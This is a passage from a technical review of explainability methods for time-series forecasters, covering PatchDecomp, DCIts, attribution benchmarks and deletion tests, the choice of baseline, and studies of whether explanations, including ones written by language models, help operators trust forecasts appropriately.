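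ŷ(*h*) = Σₚ *W*ₕ · ( *a*ₚ*Vz*ₚ + *b*ₚ*z*ₚ )

Here *a*ₚ is the attention weight of patch *p*, and *V*, *W*ₕ and *b*ₚ are numbers fixed in training. After the first step, the model combines patches only by addition, so each term in the sum is one patch's signed contribution to that hour's forecast. The model still uses attention weights, but the reader sees each one multiplied by its patch's content and converted into a price, which avoids the main problem with TFT's weights.

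In the tests with covariates, PatchDecomp predicted the next 24 hours of electricity prices in five markets from the previous week. It received the calendar and two covariates for each market, such as expected load and expected wind generation. Among the neural forecasters tested, PatchDecomp had the lowest average error in two markets and TFT had the lowest in the other three. The differences were mostly small. The largest was in Germany, where the average error was 4.96 for PatchDecomp and 4.58 for TFT.

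PatchDecomp's results were more uneven on seven common benchmarks without covariates. It did very well on hourly temperatures of electricity transformers, but on one 15-minute dataset of the same kind, its squared error was more than 1.5 times DLinear's at the middle forecast lengths. Tomioka and Yoshimura say they designed the model for interpretability and did not aim for the best accuracy.

To check the explanations, they took the 5 to 15 per cent of inputs with the largest contributions, replaced them with average values, and measured how far the forecast moved. In all five markets it moved further than when they replaced random patches, so the contributions identify inputs that matter. It also moved further than TFT's forecast did when they removed the inputs that TFT's weights ranked highest. This second comparison is less informative because the forecasters differ, and a model that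 relies on only a few patches will react more strongly to losing them.

Across five training runs, PatchDecomp highlighted roughly the same patches, mainly the last day of prices and the next day's load and generation. TFT's importances were more spread out and in some markets varied considerably between runs, consistent with the instability that Hertel and colleagues measured. PatchDecomp has no separate contribution for static inputs because it mixes them into every patch before the first step, so their influence is hidden in the contributions of the other inputs.

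### DCIts: a signed coefficient for every lag

Barić and Horvatić's model, DCIts, comes closest to the linear formula. It predicts the next value of each series *n* from all series *i* at all lags *ℓ*:

*x̂*ₙ(*t*+1) = *b*ₙ + Σᵢ Σ_ℓ α(*n*, *i*, *ℓ*) · *x*ᵢ(*t*+1−*ℓ*)

A neural network computes a new set of coefficients α for every input window. For each combination of series and lag, its Focuser outputs a number between 0 and 1, to filter out irrelevant combinations, and its Modeler outputs a signed number. The coefficient is the product of the two. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients can be negative, don't have to add up to one, and multiply the actual readings.

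Barić and Horvatić tested DCIts only on artificial data, because the true coefficients of a real system are unknown. They generated eight datasets from known rules, each with at most a handful of series. DCIts had a lower squared error on seven of them than IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a separate memory for each variable. But in an additional test with heavy noise, another attention-based network, DA-RNN, was more accurate than DCIts. The tests covered only forecasts of the next step, so they don't show how DCIts performs over a day or a week.

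The recovered coefficients were mostly close to the true ones. In a dataset with mixed positive and negative effects, a true coefficient of −0.714 came out as −0.71, and one of −1 as −0.94. To filter out chance results, Barić and Horvatić trained the model five times and kept only coefficients whose average was more than 1.95 times their standard deviation across runs.

DCIts failed in one case, where a series switched between a low level of 0.2 and a high level of 0.7 and stayed at each for a while. In the high state, the correct explanation was a constant of 0.7 with no dependence on the past, but DCIts reported a constant of about 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.49 on the series' previous value. This rule helps the forecast because the previous value is a good clue to the current state, but it isn't the rule that generated the data.

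The failure reflects a general weakness of coefficients that change with each window. Without the heater rule, the formula's forecast for the substation tomorrow is 20 + 0.5 × 80 + 1 × 12 = 72 MW. But 0.9 × 80 + 0 × 12 is also 72. A network that can set new coefficients every day could use the cold to set the load's coefficient to 0.9, then report a coefficient of zero for the cold itself. The terms would still add up to the forecast, but the explanation would leave out an input that determined it.

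Tests against known coefficients, like those of Barić and Horvatić, can detect this problem, but the true coefficients changed over time in only one of their eight datasets. GATSM and PatchDecomp have a milder version of the same weakness, since their attention weights also depend on the rest of the window.

### Exact contributions or free interactions

An additive model can't capture the interaction between load and cold at the substation with backup heaters. It adds a curve for the load to a curve for the cold, but the separate rises of 10 and 7 MW add up to 17 MW, while the joint rise is 23 MW. The closest additive model, counting each case equally, forecasts 53.5, 66.5, 63.5 and 76.5 MW instead of 55, 65, 62 and 78 MW, an error of 1.5 MW in each case.

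This model attributes 13 MW to the load and 10 MW to the cold, exactly the Shapley values of the original forecaster. The additive model calculates its forecast from these numbers, so they explain it perfectly, but the forecast is slightly wrong. The original forecast is right, but the Shapley values only summarize its calculation, splitting the heaters' 6 MW in half although the extra load needs both conditions. The advantage of the additive design is that a developer can measure its 1.5 MW error against the actual load, whereas errors in a post-hoc explanation are much harder to detect.

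Designers can restore some of the lost accuracy by adding a term for each pair of features. *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series* lists several such additive models, though not for time series. The nine features of the Beijing data would need 36 pair terms, and 40 features would need 780, so the model soon has too many terms for a person to follow.

Exact contributions need a reference, just as post-hoc attributions need a baseline. In an additive model, adding 5 MW to the load curve and subtracting 5 MW from the cold curve changes both contributions but none of the forecasts. DCIts multiplies coefficients by raw readings, so it implicitly compares each reading with zero, which is rarely the comparison a controller wants.

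If the coefficients are fixed, the controller can easily switch the reference to another day by subtracting that day's contributions, but if they change every day, the subtraction mixes changes in the inputs with changes in the model's rule.

In practice, the choice often depends on whether a forecaster is already in use. A company can apply a post-hoc method to it immediately, whereas adopting GATSM or PatchDecomp means training and validating a new model. Once trained, a readable design explains each forecast with almost no extra computation. In Hertel and colleagues' tests, TFT produced its weights in 0.03 seconds or less. SHAPformer lies between the two approaches, since its design makes exact Shapley values practical to compute but leaves the network itself as opaque as any other Transformer.

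### Dozens of variables

A formula with two inputs is easy to read, but real forecasters have many more inputs. TFT's explanation of the grocery forecasts has 28 average weights: nine for static inputs, 11 for past inputs and eight for future ones. Tomioka and Yoshimura's patch-count formula gives 47 patches for PatchDecomp's price forecasts, which makes 1,128 contributions for one day of hourly prices. With 40 series and 168 lags, DCIts would have 6,720 coefficients for each series it predicts.

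GATSM's curves are easier to review because their number depends only on the number of features, and a developer has to study them only once. The sepsis data have 40 features, so reviewing the curves might take an afternoon. But a nurse who wants to know why one patient's risk is high would still face about 1,500 input cells for a typical stay.

Related variables cause a subtler problem. If yesterday's load always rises and falls with the cold, the formulas 20 + 0.5*L* + *C* and *L* − 5 can forecast equally well, and training could produce either. With dozens of overlapping sensors, many more formulas are interchangeable. Every term in the resulting formula is readable, but its size may be largely due to chance in training, and the curve for one sensor may be a poor guide to that sensor. Repeating the training, as Barić and Horvatić did and Tomioka and Yoshimura also did, shows which terms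 are stable.

Additive designs help when there are many variables because a reader can group the contributions in any way. The terms for 24 hours, or for ten temperature sensors, add up to one total for the group, and that total is the same whether the software computes the parts separately or together. Shapley values lack this property. The substation's two evening readings, for example, received 12 MW as separate inputs and 13 MW as one block. With an additive design, an operator could start with five or six totals and break down only the one that looks odd, although a total near zero can hide large contributions that cancel out. It is not yet known whether people would find this easier, since the evaluations of TFT, GATSM, PatchDecomp and DCIts did not include a test with users.

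## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

An operator can check a load forecast against metered demand, but has no measurement of how many megawatts cold weather contributed to it. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by generating data in which they knew which inputs were informative. Each sample contained noise across 50 features and 50 time steps. In the basic design, they added 1 to a block of these values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block could help distinguish the classes. They trained neural networks to classify the samples, then checked whether attribution methods identified the block.

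They tried ten methods on four network designs and 70 datasets. The networks in their main results classified more than 95 per cent of samples correctly, so they had found the signal. The attribution methods usually found the right time steps, but marked almost every feature at those steps as important. They often did little better than a random ranking. A grid controller with such an explanation would learn that 18:00 yesterday mattered, but not whether the load or the temperature did.

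The explanations became much clearer when the researchers treated each sample as an image or joined all the features into one long series. The problem arose when a network handled time and features as separate axes, but they did not determine exactly why. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, masks each time step and measures how much the attributions change, does the same for each feature at the steps that matter, and multiplies the two results. In one test, this raised the score of plain gradients from 0.225 to 0.335, where 1 is a perfect match with the planted cells. The higher score is still poor, and the method takes much more computing. Islam and Fox later built their method on the same two steps.

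### What planted signals can miss

The 2020 benchmark covered only classifiers. Researchers have since planted signals in forecasting data too. For example, Hertel and colleagues used artificial load series to compare SHAPformer with other methods. For classification, the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) standardises how such data are generated, since each research group had been writing its own generator.

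A model may not have learned the signal that was planted in its data. If a benchmark generated the substation's loads from 20 + 0.5*L* + *C*, a network could learn the interchangeable formula *L* − 5 instead. A correct explanation of that network would attribute nothing to the cold, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object to planted signals for this reason. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their own test assumes the forecaster learned the rules behind the data.

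Ismail and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. A network may need only a few of the planted cells, so an explanation that leaves out the others can be correct.

One can check how accurately a method calculates its attributions separately from whether it calculates the right quantity. Zhao and colleagues did this for TempShap with a forecaster that has 12 input cells, few enough to run all 4,096 combinations and compute the Shapley values exactly. The target was the average of one feature at lags 2 and 3, so the influence should centre on lag 2.5. Both the exact values and TempShap's estimate centred on 2.54. The estimate was accurate here, but this doesn't settle whether Shapley values are the right thing to estimate.

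### Checking against a linear model

On real data, attribution estimates can be checked against a linear forecaster, whose coefficients give each cell's exact attribution. Zhao and colleagues did this with DLinear on weather, transformer and exchange-rate data, explaining the forecast itself instead of its error. Their estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact attributions on all three datasets. A rival estimator that considers only combinations of closely related cells reached between 0.87 and 0.99, so the check can detect a rough approximation.

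The test is still easy to pass. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients would pass it too, given the same baseline. A developer should run it to catch bugs, but passing it is no evidence that attributions are right for a network in which inputs interact or can substitute for one another.

### Two copies of the same signal

Zhao and colleagues tested stand-ins directly. In their artificial data, two features are noisy copies of one hidden signal that drives the target, and six more features are noise. They measured how much worse the forecast became without both copies, which is the pair's joint value. Then they calculated what share of it each method credited to the pair:

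| Correlation between the copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley values of single cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

At a correlation of 0.20, the shares varied too much between runs to distinguish the two methods. When the copies are nearly identical, leave-one-out misses half the value.

A small example shows the probable cause of the missing half. Suppose a forecaster averages the two copies, both are 20 MW above their mean today, and the forecast is exactly right. Replacing both copies with their mean makes the forecast 20 MW too low, for a squared error of 400. Replacing only one makes it 10 MW too low, for a squared error of 100. Leave-one-out therefore assigns 100 to each copy, or 200 of the 400 in total. The Shapley calculation instead restores the copies one at a time. The first copy restored cuts the error from 400 to 100, and the second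 removes the remaining 100. Averaged over both orders, each copy receives 200, so the pair receives the full 400.

But Shapley values don't always give the pair close to 100 per cent of its joint value. When Zhao and colleagues treated each whole feature as one player and computed the values exactly, the pair received 347 per cent, split unevenly between the copies. The pair's share depends on how the players are defined, as it did for the substation's two evening readings. Removing the entire history of one copy while keeping the other also produces an input unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may mean little.

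### Deletion curves

Deletion tests work on real data because they don't require knowing the correct attribution in advance. They rank the input cells by attribution, replace them with uninformative values starting with the highest-ranked, and record how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the first few replacements should change the output a lot. Tomioka and Yoshimura used a version of this test to check PatchDecomp.

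Islam and Fox adapted measures that Ozyegen and colleagues had proposed for forecasts to compare 11 methods on day-ahead forecasts of electricity use and road traffic. They replaced the 5 to 15 per cent of cells that each method ranked highest and measured how much the forecast changed. They also replaced all the other cells instead, which should barely change the forecast if the ranking is good. Their own method came first on both datasets, and feature ablation, which is leave-one-out for single cells, came second. Dynamask, which learns a mask showing which cells the model can do without, came last. The two leading methods score each cell by replacing it with random noise, much as the test does, so the test may favour them.

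On electricity forecasts from iTransformer, a Transformer-based model, deleting the cells that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the forecast more than for any other method, which is the best result, but so did deleting all the other cells, which is the worst. The method probably ranked some very influential cells highly and others far too low. Running only one half of the test would have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

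Deleting many cells at once can also mislead, because their effects can cancel. Suppose the cold raises tomorrow's forecast by 10 MW and a holiday lowers it by 9 MW. An explanation that ranks these two at the top is right, but deleting both moves the forecast by only 1 MW. Deleting two minor inputs that each add 3 MW moves it by 6 MW, so a worse explanation that picks those inputs scores higher. Jang and colleagues therefore delete the cells one at a time and add up the sizes of the changes, which gives 19 MW for the better explanation and 6 MW for the worse.

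The correction changed the order of the methods. Jang and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts deaths in hospital, and for the old test they masked 10 per cent of the points together:

| Method | Predictions unchanged, old test (lower is better) | Summed changes, new test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask, which learns a mask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
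| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |

On the old test, integrated gradients went from behind Extrmask to well ahead of it just by ranking the inputs that supported the prediction first. Jang and colleagues point out that the new test can also be gamed, because a ranking that alternates positive and negative inputs would inflate the sum.

An attribution method can also score well by ranking recent values highly, because they nearly always matter in forecasting. Li and colleagues tested NVExplain, which builds tables of lags against horizons, by replacing its top-ranked lags with average values. A forecast step passed if this moved the forecast by a minimum amount and clearly more than control deletions did. On weather data, NVExplain passed at 96.3 per cent of steps, TimeSHAP at 64.8 per cent and a random ranking at 7.4 per cent. But NVExplain's weather explanation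 concentrates on recent lags, and a rule that ranks lags from newest to oldest might pass too. Li and colleagues did not include such a rule, and beating a random ranking is only weak evidence that an attribution is right.

Ismail and colleagues compared deletion results with planted answers. In most cases, the methods whose deletions made accuracy fall fastest were the worst at identifying the planted cells. A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence on its own that an attribution is right.

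### What should replace a deleted value?

The result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted input. The main difficulty, described in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), is that a replacement can change a prediction whether or not the original feature was relevant. If zeros are unlike the network's training data, for example, replacing any feature with zeros will change the output. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* defines a suitable replacement as one that changes the output substantially for relevant inputs and hardly at all for irrelevant ones. Checking this requires knowing which inputs are relevant, which is what the attribution was supposed to find out. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025)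 avoids this problem by using planted signals and comparing deletion scores with the signals' known locations.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated TempShap with a deletion test on three datasets and three forecasters, each trained three times, for 27 runs in total. They ranked the cells on one set of input windows, then deleted them in steps of 10 per cent on another set, replacing each with its training average. They measured the forecast's error rather than how far the forecast moved. TempShap's ranking beat leave-one-out in 26 of the 27 runs, and in 24 it beat PAX-TS, which scores cells by how the forecast responds to local changes.

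Part of this success came from ranking the cells by signed value, which first deletes the cells that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it until last. On the weather data, the forecasts were worse midway through the deletion than with every cell masked. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the cells by absolute value instead, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 14 of the 27 runs, about what chance would give.

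They then kept the same rankings and replaced each deleted cell with an estimate inferred from the cells that remained. This is conditional imputation. Each entry shows the number of wins in 27 runs:

| TempShap's ranking | Beats leave-one-out | Beats PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, cells replaced by averages | 26 | 24 |
| Signed, cells replaced by estimates | 11 | 3 |
| Absolute, cells replaced by averages | 16 | 14 |
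| Absolute, cells replaced by estimates | 21 | 17 |

The signed ranking no longer had an advantage and mostly did worse. The estimates were poor on the transformer data, where they were worse than a plain average for 22 of 72 tested deletions. But the signed ranking also did worse than leave-one-out in 13 of the 18 runs on the other two datasets.

Zhao and colleagues leave the reason open. Part of it is probably that deletion removes little information when the remaining cells can replace it. If the substation's 18:00 reading disappears and the software infers it from the 17:00 reading, the forecaster loses almost no information, even if the missing reading ranked high. The rankings also used averages, so the test doesn't show how a ranking based on estimates would have done.

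Whether to replace a sensor's readings with averages or estimates depends on the question. Averages show what the forecaster does when a reading goes wrong, so a developer who wants to know which sensors need a backup should prefer averages or, better, the values that a broken sensor really sends. Someone deciding which sensors to stop paying for needs estimates, which show how much information is lost without a sensor.

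### Three small models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), released in July, examines the same difficulty in models small enough to write on one line. Each forecasts the next value from an older value *x*₁ and a newer value *x*₂, with fixed numbers β, γ and δ:

- *f*₁ = β*x*₂
- *f*₂ = β*x*₂ + γ*x*₁
- *f*₃ = β*x*₂ + γ(*x*₂ − δ*x*₁)

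The series is autocorrelated, meaning its values depend on earlier ones. The newer value is δ times the older one plus noise for *f*₁ and *f*₂, and exactly δ times the older one for *f*₃.

How much credit should the older value receive? In *f*₁ it should get none, since it influences the forecast only by way of the newer value. In *f*₂ it has its own term and should get some. In *f*₃ the bracket is always zero on real data, so the model always gives the same forecast as *f*₁, and the paper's criterion again requires no credit. The scores below are averages of the size of the older value's attribution:

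| Method | *f*₁, should be zero | *f*₂, should be above zero | *f*₃, should be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and integrated gradients pass the first two cases and fail the third. ShapTime, which computes Shapley values for stretches of time, and TS-MULE, a version of LIME for time series, also credit the older value in *f*₁. ShapTime's error is large, but TS-MULE's score is only 0.01. The same score counts as a success for Dynamask on *f*₂, so the verdicts depend heavily on the threshold below which a score is treated as zero.

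FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with a plausible one from a trained generator, while Dynamask blurs it with its neighbours. None of the three gives false credit, but FIT and WinIT miss the real influence in *f*₂. Dynamask is the only method to pass three tests, though it came last in Islam and Fox's deletion tests. A team that relied on a single test could therefore choose either the best or the worst method, depending on the test.

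The paper's theory also claims more than its scores support. It argues that SHAP must credit the older value, *x*₁, in *f*₁, whether the software fills in absent inputs independently or infers them from the known ones. The argument holds when absent inputs are inferred. It fails when they are filled in independently, because *x*₁ doesn't appear in the formula, and KernelSHAP gave it zero.

### Is the third case a failure?

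An example with invented values shows the disagreement. Suppose β is 1 and γ and δ are both 0.5, so that *f*₃ = 1.5*x*₂ − 0.25*x*₁. On an ordinary day, the older value *x*₁ is 80 and the newer value *x*₂ is 40, and both *f*₁ and *f*₃ forecast 40. If the older reading fails and arrives as zero, *f*₁ still forecasts 40, but *f*₃ forecasts 60.

A developer would want to know that *f*₃ is vulnerable to a fault that would not affect *f*₁, and an attribution of zero for the older value would hide this weakness. For this purpose, KernelSHAP's attribution is more useful, but it scores worse on the test because it reflects how the model actually behaves.

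There is also a good case for the criterion. The two models agree on every real input, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other, and which of them a training run produces may be an accident. An operator who sees the older value lowering the forecast on an ordinary day could take this for a fact about demand. Here are the Shapley values for that ordinary day, with a baseline of zero for both inputs:

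| How the software fills in an absent input | *f*₁, older | *f*₁, newer | *f*₃, older | *f*₃, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 0 | +40 | −20 | +60 |
| Infers it from the other input | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Setting absent inputs to zero gives different explanations for two models that always agree in practice. Inferring the absent inputs gives both models the same explanation, but attributes half of the forecast to the older value even in *f*₁, which never uses it. Neither method gives the older value zero attribution in both models, as the paper's criterion requires.

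The criterion fails when the relation between the inputs is exact, because it gives no credit to an input that adds nothing once all the others are known. If *x*₂ is always half of *x*₁, each value can be calculated from the other, so the newer value adds nothing either. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the forecast with no causes. This is an extreme case of the weakness that leave-one-out has with redundant copies.

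Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of filling in absent inputs. Filling them in independently of the inputs that are present makes explanations true to the model, because an input the model never uses gets no credit. Inferring them from the inputs that are present makes explanations true to the data, because inputs that carry the same information share the credit.

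Their examples show when each is useful. In one, a model estimates whether a loan applicant will default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set the top ones to their average values. The estimated risk fell much faster with the explanations true to the model. This was almost guaranteed, since in a linear model those attributions measure exactly what setting a feature to its average does. But the test is still relevant, because a rejected applicant would want to know what to change.

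In the other example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. A sparse linear model picked out some genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest. Explanations true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. They therefore suit a biologist who uses the model only to find the genes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations true to the model suit most uses of explainable AI, and I think they suit most questions about forecasters too. Explanations true to the data can still reveal a hidden dependence. In a health model that did not take body mass index as an input, such an explanation credited that feature because it correlates with waist size, which the model did use. Similarly, a developer could find that a forecaster without temperature data is picking up the weather from past load.

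Hertel and colleagues call SHAPformer's explanations true to both the model and the data, but this is hard to confirm on real data. On the TransnetBW data, past load is the main influence in SHAPformer's explanations, while PermutationSHAP, applied to an ordinary Transformer of nearly equal accuracy, puts more weight on the hour and the weekday. Hertel and colleagues regard both as reasonable ways to forecast load. They trust SHAPformer's explanations more because they did better on artificial data. But the correct attributions for the real data are unknown, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the explanations and how much from the forecasting models.

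### Inputs that could never occur

The third model matters because many attribution methods run real forecasters on impossible inputs, like an *x*₂ that isn't half of *x*₁. Hertel and colleagues mention scrambled calendars, temperatures of 30 °C in winter and sudden jumps in load. Attributions computed from such off-manifold inputs may describe the network accurately and still be useless for explaining a forecast for an ordinary day.

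Integrated gradients has this problem along its whole path. With a baseline of zero, it shrinks every value in the window together. Jang and colleagues point out that the intermediate windows may resemble nothing in the training data. They add that the relations between time steps never break, so the method can't show what happens when they do. Their method, TIMING, keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while shrinking the rest. On the hospital data, it raised the score on their new test from 0.342 to 0.366. The gain is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is modest evidence that this helps.

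In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the timing of a feature's influence was fairly robust to the choice of baseline, even though that choice reversed the deletion results. When they replaced averages with samples from the data, the centre of the top feature's influence moved by at most 1.4 lags in a 24-step window. When they used inferred values instead, it moved by about one lag or less in eight of nine combinations of dataset and forecaster, and by three lags in the ninth.

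A developer can repeat an explanation with two or three reasonable baselines with little effort. If the main conclusion changes, the explanation mostly reflects the choice of baseline.

### Stability across training runs

Another check is to retrain the forecaster and see whether the explanation changes. In Hertel and colleagues' five training runs, SHAPformer's importance values varied by 1.60 percentage points on load and 1.82 on prices. Month, temperature and holidays have similar importance in the load forecasts, so retraining could change their order. A gap of one or two points between features is therefore weak evidence that one matters more than the other.

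These figures describe averages over 1,000 forecasts. A single forecast's attributions could vary more, and an operator sees those.

Stability doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a method that produced the same ranking for every model would be perfectly stable but useless. KernelSHAP's importance values varied by only 0.50 points on load and 0.83 on prices, much less than SHAPformer's, but KernelSHAP had the largest error of all the methods on artificial data with known answers.

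If two training runs produce forecasters that rely on different inputs, a faithful method should give different explanations, so instability isn't always a flaw in the method. To separate the causes, a developer can explain one fixed model several times. Zhao and colleagues did this with eight sets of random orderings. At their usual number of orderings, the top feature's profile over the window hardly changed in eight of nine cases. The exception was a Transformer for exchange rates, where the fine detail of the profile remained uncertain. Any variation between training runs beyond what the fixed model shows must come from the training.

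*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution methods for time-series classifiers on several such checks, and no method was best on all of them. Methods that alter the inputs gave more stable explanations when the input changed slightly, while gradient methods were faster and better at predicting how the output responds to changes. Some tests did not distinguish between the methods. On an anomaly dataset, for example, all 12 needed only 1 per cent of the data points to restore 90 per cent of the network's original predictions.

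Mercier and colleagues also included a check for methods whose attributions are stable but worthless. They randomised the network's trained parameters and recomputed the attributions. If the attributions barely change, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

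## Do explanations help operators trust a forecast when they should?

An attribution can describe a forecasting model correctly without helping the person who reads it. If seeing attributions makes a grid controller more likely to accept every forecast, the controller will do better when the forecast is good and worse when it is bad. Experiments on this question seem to disagree, partly because some measure how people feel about a system and others measure what they do with its output.

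### Felt trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), describe felt trust as a willingness to delegate to a system and accept the risk of doing so. They distinguish this state of mind from trustworthiness, which covers properties of the system such as competence and reliability. Researchers measure felt trust with either a questionnaire about the whole system or a rating after each prediction.

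Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far people act on the output. For a yes-or-no output, researchers count how often people go along with it. For a number, they can compare people's estimates from before and after they see it. Suppose a controller at the invented substation expects 60 MW, sees the forecast of 78 MW and schedules 72 MW. The controller has moved 12 of the 18 MW towards the forecast, a reliance of two-thirds.

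Whether the change was wise depends on the actual load. If the load is 74 MW, the change cut the controller's error from 14 MW to 2 MW. If it is 60 MW, the change raised the error from zero to 12 MW. Appropriate reliance means following a forecast when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following bad forecasts is over-reliance, which the EU's AI Act expects human overseers to guard against, and ignoring good ones is under-reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, a study needs the actual outcomes and enough cases in which the system was wrong, because if the system is nearly always right, any display that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement.

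Trust is calibrated if it tracks how well the system performs. Ventura and colleagues measured this with 418 people in the UK, who each saw 15 predictions of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the image regions that influenced the model. The researchers compared people's ratings with the model's accuracy.

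Five groups received different introductions to the system. Only one introduction reliably affected calibration, and only in ratings of single cases. It warned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the prediction a lot. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they were never told the correct diagnoses. They also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, so answers to a trust questionnaire may be less precise than they look.

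### LIME and SHAP for a sales forecast

An early test on forecasts measured only how people felt. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) describes work with Futurice, a Helsinki consultancy that wanted to know how its sales activities affected the number of deals it closed. The model forecast monthly deals from activities in recent months, with an average error of 9.29 per cent.

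In one study, 60 people recruited from a university environment each saw ten forecasts. Twenty saw LIME explanations, 20 saw SHAP explanations, and 20 saw only the inputs and the forecast. The first two groups said whether the explanation had helped them understand the prediction, and the third said whether they understood it. Of the 200 answers in each group, 86 were yes with LIME, 82 with SHAP and 7 without an explanation.

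Saluja and colleagues conclude that explanations drastically improved trust. Asked whether the explanations were good enough for them to trust the predictions, 55 per cent of the LIME group and 32 per cent of the SHAP group agreed. Overall, people who saw explanations said no more often than yes. The gap between them and the third group, which saw no explanations, is large, but the groups answered different questions. The third group also had little to go on, because the researchers had rescaled the inputs to protect the company's data. The participants made no decisions based on the forecasts, so the study can't show whether explanations would have led them to rely on the forecasts more, or more wisely.

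The two methods also explained the same forecast differently. For December 2018, LIME's most important feature was the time sales staff spent in meetings, which lowered the forecast. SHAP's was the number of meetings about top clients in November, which raised it. Only three of the top five features were the same. Yet nearly equal shares of the two groups felt that the explanations helped, so feeling that one understands a forecast is poor evidence that the explanation is correct.

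### Explanations written by language models

Many operators would find a few sentences easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, and language models can now write such explanations. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had language models explain forecasts of yearly series on topics such as tourism. Given the past values and the forecast, the model wrote two or three sentences about trends, cycles and variability. It did not name any input features, because each series had no data other than its own past values.

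Aksu and colleagues scored explanations by simulatability, which is how closely a reader given the explanation and the past values can predict the model's forecast. They used GPT-4 as the reader, then checked the scores with people, who drew their own forecasts for 20 series, first without the explanation and then with it. Explanations that the automated scores had classed as useful improved people's forecasts by 5 per cent, and the others made them 11 per cent worse.

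The test is a limited guide to trust because it measures whether an explanation helps GPT-4 guess the forecast, whereas an operator already has the forecast and needs to know whether to believe it. An explanation that mentions "a leveling off" reveals the forecast's shape, which makes it easier to guess. For tourism series and a neural forecaster called DeepAR, GPT-4's error when guessing the forecast was 0.455 without an explanation, 0.291 with one, and 0.341 with an explanation of a random forecast. An explanation of the wrong forecast therefore provided about 70 per cent of the improvement. Aksu and colleagues attribute this to their method of writing explanations, which is designed to aid forecasting.

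In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecast explanations written by language models help with decisions. Their XGBoost model predicts a French household's electricity use for the coming week from the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two older language models, turned the SHAP values for each forecast into at most six bullet points. In an earlier study, the group's best texts of this kind had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

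The same two language models then acted as judges, standing in for non-expert readers. The judges saw the inputs, the forecast and its SHAP values, with or without the written explanation, and carried out several tasks on 60 test weeks:

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is (four classes) | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
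| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Accept a forecast made from sound data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Flag a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The study found no clear sign of a benefit in the others, though with 60 weeks it could have missed a modest one.

For the last task, the researchers corrupted the past consumption values by lowering them in the cold season and raising them in the warm season, then reran the forecaster, the SHAP calculation and the language models. The resulting texts described the SHAP values faithfully and presented them as sensible, without mentioning that consumption was far from normal for the season. Judges who read them missed 85 per cent of the bad forecasts. They were also slightly more willing to accept the good ones, so part of the effect may be a greater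 willingness to accept any forecast.

The result shows why a faithful explanation does not guarantee a sound forecast. Suppose the invented substation's load meter fails on a cold day and reports 20 MW instead of 80 MW. The explanation "Yesterday's low load reduces the forecast" would correctly describe the calculation and might reassure a controller. But an attribution does not include the useful information, which is that a load of 20 MW is very unusual in that weather.

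The paper's subtitle calls such texts "trust heuristics" rather than decision aids, but the evidence that they act as trust heuristics is weaker. In a separate test, some judges received a text written for a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.90, compared with 3.95 for judges with the right text and 3.81 for those with none. This suggests that any fluent text raises confidence, but the differences are small, and the one between the wrong text and no text just missed statistical significance. In the first task, most of the rise in confidence came from adding the SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the text did not raise it significantly further.

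The larger limitation is that no people took part. Lukassen and colleagues think it plausible that people would be misled even more, since they are typically more susceptible to fluent writing. But people may also know things the judges failed to use, such as what a normal January looks like in their region.

### Shapley charts in decisions about risk

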